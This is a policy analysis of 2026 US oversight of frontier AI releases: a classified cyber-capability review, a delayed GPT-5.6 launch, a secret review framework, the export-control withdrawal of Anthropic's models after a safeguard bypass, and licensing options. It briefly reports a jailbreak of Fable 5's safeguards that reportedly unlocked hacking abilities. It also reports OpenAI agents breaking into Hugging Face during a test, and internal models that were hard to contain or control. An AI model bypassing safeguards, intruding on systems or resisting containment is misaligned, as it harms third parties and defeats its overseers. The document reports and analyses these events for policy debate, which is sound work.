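A developer can also refuse the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and of how well people can monitor its reasoning. A week after OpenAI published the card, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The decision worried British officials, who had no way to reverse it.

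### What Executive Order 14409 set up

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 contains a procedure for reviewing models with strong hacking abilities before release.

The procedure begins with a benchmark. The Treasury, the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name) and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. They had to consult NIST but did not have to give it the lead, although its centre had been testing models for two years. The benchmark does not measure capabilities in biology or chemistry, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the procedure.

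The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, then sets the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult White House advisers and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, but doesn't need their agreement. The threshold is classified too, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies, which is the only reliable way to find out unless officials have told the developer the threshold.

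If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Under the order, those partners get the model before the public does, though press reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave officials three days would still be following the order. The order sets no timetable for the period when only the partners have the model.

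The developer and the government choose the partners together to promote innovation and protect critical infrastructure. In the same order, Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to confirm software flaws and coordinate their repair. These provisions could help defenders use the time before a general release. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

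The section ends by stating that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Under another clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't use the order to challenge the decision in court.

The order sets a threshold for review but no standard for what is acceptable. Suppose the threshold were 50% on the benchmark and a new model scored 70%. Officials would know to examine it, but the order gives them no way to decide whether 70% is too dangerous for general release, whether good safeguards would make it acceptable, or how much benefit would justify the remaining risk. A developer whose model passed review would learn that 70% had been acceptable once, but little about whether the next model would pass.

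NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more positive. It argues that a workable mandatory system would need a benchmark able to detect when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, and that such a benchmark is a stronger basis for one than President Biden's 2023 order provided. A good benchmark would help any later regulator, but two governments could agree on a model's score and still disagree about whether the model should be released.

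### The GPT-5.6 preview

The government started influencing releases before the procedure was ready. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, five weeks before the deadline for completing the framework. At the government's request, it launched the model that day to only about 20 approved partners. In a public post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and promised to make the model generally available as fast as possible.

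OpenAI described the arrangement differently in public and in private. Its announcement referred to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". But McNeal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". If OpenAI was only informing officials, a customer could start work unless somebody objected. Requiring approval would make every customer wait for an official to say yes, which is much closer to a licence and would have officials choosing between competing businesses.

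OpenAI complied with the request because it thought doing so was the best way to widen access. But it objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. CNBC reported that month on the government's control of access to new models, and the White House denied that it approves releases.

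The denial may be legally correct, since the order gives officials no approval power and OpenAI could have ignored the request. But in practice, a company that has agreed to wait until officials are satisfied needs their approval.

The limited preview lasted only 12 days. A delay that short is unlikely to do much to slow American innovation or hand Chinese rivals a victory, the two effects RANE warned the administration's restrictions could have. Uncertainty is probably the larger problem, because a customer planning to build a product on the next model can't know whether it will arrive on the announced date, and OpenAI could not have told them.

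The benefit is uncertain too. Twelve days is very little time for 20 organisations to find flaws, write repairs and get everyone to install them. It may have been enough for officials to finish their own tests, which is a reasonable goal, but that testing would be better done before the launch date. Because officials had no published standard for the model to meet, outsiders can't easily tell whether the risk had fallen by 8 July or officials had become more comfortable with it.

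### The August framework

The White House said it completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the final text with representatives of more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026).

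Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended such meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, they said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It exempts open-weight models. One source described the government's approach to the definition as "you know what I mean". The classified threshold may define the terms more precisely for hacking. But if "national security risks" also includes biological weapons or any other risk that concerns an official, the framework would be broader than the order behind it.

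During the review, developers would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did. These precautions make theft less likely before release. But the Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems could become a target if they hold sensitive details about models and cyber threats.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible. Testing late helps because early and late versions of a model can differ a lot in what they can do, and testers need to try the safeguards the public will get. But the pressure to release is also greatest by then, so officials may let a problem pass if it would take three months to fix. It would be better to test the model's abilities early and its safeguards late, though this would take more of the testers' time.

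Several officials share responsibility for the reviews. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) names the National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary as leaders, and reports that the White House had not put any one department or official in charge. Sharing the decision makes it harder for one official to do a company a favour, but it also leaves a developer unsure whose agreement is enough and makes it hard to say afterwards who made a mistake.

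The framework also has no process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before a model's release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a check shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent the break-in. With a reporting rule, other developers would at least have learned what went wrong.

### Which parts need to be secret

A White House official defended keeping the framework private by telling Axios that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government may be free to withhold the text, but that isn't a reason to do so. There are better arguments for secrecy, but they apply much more to some parts of a review than to others.

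| Part of the review | Reason to keep it secret | Reason to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | Developers could train models on them, and attackers could copy them | Outside experts could check whether the test is any good |
| Threshold | It could reveal which attacks the government fears most | Developers could plan, and outsiders could check that officials treat them alike |
| Names of trusted partners | Thieves would know whose accounts to target | Competitors could see whether officials were playing favourites |
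| Who decides, how long they have and how to object | Officials can change their approach without a public argument | Every developer would know what to do |

The government has withheld both the benchmark tasks and the procedure. The case for keeping the tasks secret is strong, but the case for withholding the procedure is weak because publishing it would not tell an attacker anything useful. Trump's order requires classifying the benchmark but not the framework.

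The need for flexibility is a better argument for leaving the rules unpublished. Officials were still learning how to run these reviews, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the government cleared GPT-5.6. A detailed rule written for the earlier model might have been wrong for the later one. But officials could publish a procedure and revise it every few months, as Anthropic does with its own policy. Developers may also be franker about a model's weaknesses in private, and officials could keep those conversations confidential while publishing the rules.

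The present arrangement favours companies that were at the meetings. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in a letter to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. Officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. Semafor reported industry concerns that firms without a briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. That would harm safety as well as fairness, because a newcomer with a dangerous model may need the government's help more than OpenAI does.

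The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to the text, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose institute depends on early access to American models.

### Models released since August

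*OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the start of that release on 3 September. OpenAI presented the decision as its own, made under its Preparedness Framework. In late September, it pulled the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1, over security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*).

On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to everyone and offered Mythos 5.2 through its two verification programmes. The US government helped to develop one programme and helps to review some applicants for the other, so officials still have some influence over who gets the least restricted models. But a standing programme with published requirements is a big improvement on choosing customers one by one at launch.

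The government's best-documented request for a delay involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was less dangerous than GPT-6 Astra. Sol later failed the Zero Energy hacking test, which Astra passed every time. There may be good reasons for this, since OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards by September, and officials in June could not have known how Sol would do in a test from the autumn. They may also have asked for changes to Astra in private. When reviews are confidential, outsiders may be unable to tell whether officials requested a delay or the company chose it.

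### Voluntary review or unwritten licence

Critics with very different politics have said the system amounts to licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made a similar charge on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued that the government now sets the standards for new models, chooses who gets them early and decides when the public can have them.

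Their main evidence is that two weeks before the GPT-5.6 launch, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI's managers would have known about that when officials asked them to limit a release. According to 高's article, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the result a system of soft compliance. She thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

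Reddy says in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used the voluntary system to shape the release of two models within weeks. That is a fair description of GPT-5.6's release, but the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export-control powers, which are not voluntary.

Companies sometimes have good reasons to volunteer. Just Security points out that firms often join voluntary schemes out of self-interest, and that this one could give both the White House and the industry more power. A developer gets advice from people who know what foreign hackers are doing, and may get political cover if something later goes wrong. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source saying the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

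A developer that would refuse a delay if offered only an incentive may agree to it under threat. Suppose, for illustration, that a two-week delay would cost a developer $100 million, while the government's advice and goodwill are worth $20 million. The developer should refuse. Now suppose it also believes that refusing carries a 10% chance of an order that would cost it $1 billion. Refusing now has an expected cost of $120 million, including the lost advice and goodwill. That is more than the delay would cost, so the developer agrees.

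That calculation doesn't include how dangerous the model is. The developer would accept the same delay for a harmless model, and would refuse a delay costing $200 million even for a model dangerous enough to need it. Officials may well threaten only developers whose models worry them, and then the pressure would roughly match the danger. But nobody outside the government can check this unless officials explain their decisions.

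A formal licence would give the developer some protection, such as a written standard, a deadline, reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. The present system gives developers no legal right to any of these. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could exploit this, for example by secretly giving his own party early access to a model before an election, or by holding up a release while a competitor in which his family has invested goes ahead. These cases are hypothetical, and the organisation accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but a secret procedure would make such abuse hard to detect. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what standards it uses.

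The system is also voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service lists three ways it could miss a danger: a major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. Requiring a licence would address the first problem, but not necessarily the other two. So a government that relies on informal pressure may be too strict with companies that fear it and unable to influence those that don't.

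For GPT-5.6, the critics' description seems about right. Officials asked for the restriction, had a say in who got access and decided when to lift it, and OpenAI had recently seen what could happen to a company that displeased them. The public evidence is much weaker for the models since August. A good test would be a developer that refused a request and released its model without retaliation. Britain has had such a case with Mythos 5.1. To persuade people that its reviews are voluntary, the White House could publish how many requests it makes and how often developers refuse.

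### A discovery that came before any release

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

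In this case the companies were withholding knowledge rather than a model. A few maintainers can often repair a software flaw in days, but replacing a widely used form of cryptography requires changes by organisations everywhere. If the companies published the methods now, attackers could use them long before most of those organisations had finished. Saying nothing, however, would have given the organisations less reason to hurry. Announcing the weakness without describing it is a compromise, but capable attackers also learn that there is something to look for.

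The compromise also has drawbacks for honest people. Operators of affected systems don't know which systems to fix first, and most researchers can't check the claim. Britain's cybersecurity agency could check it because the US government had briefed the agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the news, even though the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

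Telling the government first gives it power over who else finds out. The NSA has a conflict of interest. It protects American networks but also reads foreign communications, so it could gain from leaving some weaknesses in place. In this case, it urged on 2 December that the operators of the most sensitive US networks speed up their switch to the newer standards.

The review procedure in Executive Order 14409 might not have caught any of this. It gives officials access to a model shortly before trusted partners get it, and these models were still in internal testing. If the companies had waited for that review before telling anyone, the government would have learned about the weaknesses later, or never if the companies had decided not to release the models.

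## Government orders to withdraw a model

On 12 June 2026, two weeks before officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had been out for three days. Nobody had agreed beforehand how much danger was acceptable, so the government and Anthropic had to argue about the standard and the facts at the same time while customers waited.

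### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told officials on Thursday evening and that at least five other companies also called them. According to a source at Anthropic, officials told the company at 1 p.m. on Friday to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", which they did not describe. Anthropic left the models running. Shortly after 5 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

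The letter required a government licence before any foreign national could use the models, anywhere in the world, including many people living in the US and some of Anthropic's own staff. It did not tell Anthropic to switch the models off, but the company couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it cut off everybody. Lutnick seems to have intended this. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not keep the model available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

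Automated work stopped halfway through, and companies rushed to replace Fable 5 with rivals' models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). The order also cut off the UK AI Security Institute while it was testing the models, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. The institute was one of the few outside bodies equipped to judge how dangerous they were.

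On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to some US organisations while Anthropic negotiated wider access.

### What the government found unacceptable

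Reuters reported that Lutnick, in his letter, cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). But Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026).

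Officials and people close to them gave journalists other reasons. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the bypass had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Another source told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and either fixed the problem or paused access.

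Each reason implies a different standard. The terms on which Fable 5 returned are probably a better guide to the standard officials actually used than anything they told reporters.

| Possible standard | Did Fable 5 meet it on its return? |
|---|---|
| No successful jailbreaks | No. Anthropic still expected people to find some |
| No jailbreak that gives attackers new abilities | Probably, but Anthropic says it had met this standard all along |
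| No release until the government has strengthened its own systems | Unknown |
| No use by hostile intelligence services | Hard to guarantee for a product open to the public |
| The developer fixes a problem or pauses when officials ask | Yes, after 18 days |

A ban on all successful jailbreaks would explain the model's withdrawal but not its return. A ban on jailbreaks that give new abilities would explain the withdrawal only if Anthropic's tests were wrong. The duty to act when officials ask explains both the withdrawal and the return. It also fits White House adviser David Sacks's statement that Amodei had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to fix anything.

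Governments can reasonably expect a developer to respond to a safety report, but this duty doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be. A company could obey every request and still release a very dangerous model, or be ordered to withdraw a harmless one because it argued with officials.

### Did the bypass give attackers anything new?

Anthropic, which wanted its models back, tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* says that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

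Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, though Moussouris appears to have been the only outsider who had read the research. Officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, according to Fortune (2026).

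Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon demonstrated. Someone who bypassed the same safeguard and tried more difficult targets might have obtained help that no other model could give. Mowshowitz doubts this but suggests a test. Testers would take real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could find and exploit but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could not. They would then compare people using the bypass on Fable 5 with people using the other two models. This would measure uplift directly, and a government could prepare the software before any jailbreak appeared.

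Anthropic has the better case on the public evidence. It named the models it tested, so others can repeat the comparison, while the government has published no test showing that the bypass gave attackers anything new.

### Would the same rule stop every release?

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, that standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is right if the rule is that no jailbreak may ever succeed. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Even if only one in a million tried to get past the safeguards, hundreds of people would be trying, and the rule would require every attempt to fail.

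The argument is weaker against a rule that covers only the most dangerous models. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pass the bar Mythos had set, so such a rule would have left them on sale in June. It would have stopped more releases as rivals caught up with Mythos, and OpenAI had probably caught up by September.

Anthropic's argument is also compatible with a duty to repair serious jailbreaks quickly. A developer cannot promise that its safeguards will never fail, but it can promise to investigate a report within hours and to restrict the affected ability if the report is serious. Anthropic met roughly this kind of demand when it built a new classifier. In June, however, it lacked an agreed way to decide whether a report was serious enough to act on. Its severity scale is meant to provide one.

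### Acting before anyone is harmed

Officials did not need to wait for an attack. If a serious jailbreak had leaked, attackers could have used it within hours, while victims might have taken weeks to discover the damage. Withdrawing a model can also be reversed, unlike the theft of a hospital's records. Mowshowitz considers the alarm over Fable 5 baseless, but he still thinks the White House needs to be able to demand that such a model go offline and deserves some deference in an emergency. He also thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down while it argued its case.

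These points justify a short withdrawal better than a long one. Suppose, with invented figures, that each day without the models costs their users $50 million and that a successful attack would cost $10 billion. A two-day withdrawal would cost $100 million, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an attack by at least one percentage point. An 18-day withdrawal would cost $900 million, so it would have to lower that chance by at least nine points. Officials could reasonably take a one-point risk seriously based on a phone call. They would need much better evidence of a nine-point risk, and they could probably gather some during a two-day withdrawal.

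The withdrawal of Mythos 5 is harder to defend on these grounds. A jailbreak matters less when a model's users have passed vetting to do advanced security work. Some of those users were looking for flaws in important software, so withdrawing the model may have increased the danger from attackers.

Officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. According to Axios, the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use an earlier version. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had revoked that access, which involved a global telecoms firm, and had not needed the threat to do so. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that suspicions about a China-linked group also contributed to the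 June order. Anthropic said that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the problem was one partner's access, the government could have asked Anthropic to end it.

### What each side gave up

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, though Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a figure. Whether the added protection justifies the extra blocking depends on what the bypass had exposed. If it exposed only routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintains, the classifier takes help away from honest programmers and prevents almost no harm, but if it exposed something worse, preventing that harm easily justifies some extra interruptions. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5 would resist a new one.

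Users may not have borne the full cost for long, because Fable 5.1 later gained more freedom to look for flaws. Anthropic's other commitments should last longer:

- early access for government testers to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them
- quick notice of serious jailbreaks and misuse, and advance sight of the company's reports on attackers
- dedicated teams and computing power for joint research
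- help in developing a shared voluntary standard for the industry

The government gained less than this list suggests, because some of the items continue cooperation that was already nearly two years old. The early testing and the warnings about jailbreaks address the problem officials raised, but computing power for government research has little to do with it. If officials can obtain unrelated help by ordering a model withdrawn, they have a reason to do so even when the danger is slight.

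Anthropic's models came back online while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that investors would have worried about the government's ability to turn off its products at will. The settlement reduced that risk but did not remove it. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) explains that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. His letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic's customers, who had lost access for more than two weeks, had no part in the talks.

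### Using export law as a recall power

No American law lets officials recall an AI model, so the Commerce Department used its power over exports. It sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department regularly sends such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs.

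The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US also counts as an export to that person's home country, so an export order could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

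It is doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model stays on the developer's computers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

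The department could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though skilled engineers can reconstruct the source code from it. Copying a model through its answers is similarly laborious.

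The rule about military intelligence also names particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreigner, including citizens of allies such as Britain. Nationality is a poor way to distinguish dangerous users from safe ones, since an American criminal could exploit a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis at least plausible. He suggests that some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone develop or use cyberattack tools. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would then have to show that Anthropic's safeguards did not reliably stop such answers, the point on which the two sides disagreed.

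Nobody had a good opportunity to settle the question in court. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with software developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later, leaving little for a judge to end. Anthropic did not sue. Mowshowitz guessed that it would probably have won on the law, but that suing would have ended most of its chances of a political settlement. The company that such an order hurts most may therefore be less willing than others to challenge it.

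### Evidence, review and equal treatment

Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. A source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had notified officials several times and that they did not object. A written procedure would have recorded whether officials approved the release or merely did not object to it. Executive Order 14409 had called for a procedure, but officials had until August to write it.

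Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) asked what technical tests supported the order, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. A developer would need most of these answers before it could try to comply.

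At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said that CAISI, the department's testing centre, was responsible for such assessments, and that a letter of this kind did not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the demand to take the models down, so CAISI would have had to work quickly unless officials had started looking earlier. Anthropic reports that CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide withdrawal.

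The government treated Anthropic differently from its rivals, possibly with good reason, since Mythos 5 may well have been the most dangerous model available in June. But officials did not publish the threshold it had crossed, and Anthropic said that rivals' models also had the abilities described in Amazon's report. Kessler told the committee that other companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the executive order.

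Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made people more suspicious. In February the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic, concerned about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, refused to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes." The department made the designation under two separate laws, and courts have split over it. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that a federal judge struck down one version in August for violating Anthropic's constitutional rights. An appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

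Neither ruling concerned the export order. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. In September Lutnick said he trusted the company because "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." None of this proves that the government acted out of spite, but the order contained no standard against which anyone could check the government's motives.

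### How food recalls work

An emergency power in American food law deals with several of these objections. Under the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can force a recall if it finds a reasonable probability that contaminated food, or food with an undeclared allergen, will cause serious illness or death. It must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the FDA can order it to stop distribution at once, but must offer a hearing within two days. The agency then either orders a recall or changes or cancels its first order. Companies nearly always cooperate, and the FDA did not order a recall under this law until 2018.

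Under a similar law for AI, officials could still have stopped Fable 5 that Friday evening. By Sunday they would have had to explain their evidence, and Anthropic could have presented its comparison with other models. Officials would also have had to show that harm was probable, so Anthropic's attitude by phone would not have been enough to justify the order.

Food is easier to judge than a model because no test of how much a jailbreak helps an attacker is as reliable as laboratory tests for salmonella. Inspectors can also usually limit a recall to certain batches. The closest equivalent for a model would be to restrict one ability. For example, Anthropic could probably have sent every cybersecurity request to an older model for a few days while Fable 5 continued to handle all other requests.

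A mistaken withdrawal is also easier to reverse for a model than for food, because companies usually have to destroy recalled food. A law on AI recalls could therefore let officials withdraw a model for two days on weaker evidence than the FDA needs, as long as they then had to produce stronger evidence or let the model return.

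## Licensing and other approval by statute

A licensing law requires the developer to apply before a model is put into use and show that it is safe enough, whereas a recall law requires officials to show that a model already in use is dangerous. If the danger is uncertain, the model therefore stays off the market under a licensing law but remains on it under a recall law.

### How a licence would work

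The law first has to define who needs a licence. A legislature could require developers to test every model above a compute threshold, and to submit a full application only for models that score above a capability threshold.

Updates need a rule too. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, would require a new public report after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature. An update that only made the model better at hacking might not count, unless officials covered it in the regulations the bill would require them to write.

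The applicant would submit its test results, a report on how well its safeguards withstood skilled attackers, and a plan for monitoring users. If benefits count toward approval under the law, the applicant would also have to show what they are and why a narrower release would not deliver most of them.

The decision to grant approval could rest with a cabinet secretary or with commissioners who serve fixed terms. A secretary can act quickly and answers to an elected president, but the president may pressure the secretary to help a friend or punish a critic. Commissioners are harder to pressure but usually slower.

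A deadline helps only if the law also specifies what happens when the regulator misses it. Under automatic approval, an understaffed agency will license models it has not examined, while automatic refusal lets the agency block a model by doing nothing. A compromise would let the developer release the model to vetted users until the regulator decides.

A licence can also carry conditions. Suppose a developer applies on 1 March and the regulator has 45 days to decide. In April the regulator grants a six-month licence for general release, on condition that only vetted users get help with writing exploits and that the developer repeats the tests after each big update. In June somebody publishes a serious jailbreak. The regulator suspends the model's cybersecurity functions, hears the developer's case two days later, and lifts the suspension once a new classifier works. If the developer had hidden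 the jailbreak, the regulator could have revoked the whole licence. The developer could appeal a suspension or revocation to a court, which would need the regulator's written reasons to review the decision.

### Company, training run, internal use or release

A government could require permission at four points, and at each one it would know different things.

| What needs permission | What the regulator can judge | What it can miss |
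|---|---|---|
| The company | Its security, managers, owners and record | How dangerous a particular model is |
| A training run | Compute, containment and forecasts of ability | Abilities that nobody predicted |
| Internal use | Test results, monitoring, and which systems the model can reach | What outsiders would do with the model |
| Release | The finished model and its safeguards | Theft, escape and other harm before release |

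Governments license a bank as a whole rather than approving each loan. Licensing AI companies this way would be the quickest method, but revoking a company's licence would shut down its harmless models along with the dangerous one, so a regulator would rarely dare to do it.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how governments could gradually come to require approval for training runs. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval, as is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Belfield expected the burden to fall on only the handful of companies capable of such runs, each once or twice a year. Only companies that complied would have access to large numbers of advanced chips. The proposal assumes that dangerous abilities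 will keep requiring enormous amounts of compute, and Belfield accepts that it would be much less compelling otherwise.

A rule that covers only release, the focus of most public debate, would now miss powerful models that companies have not released. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that some staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

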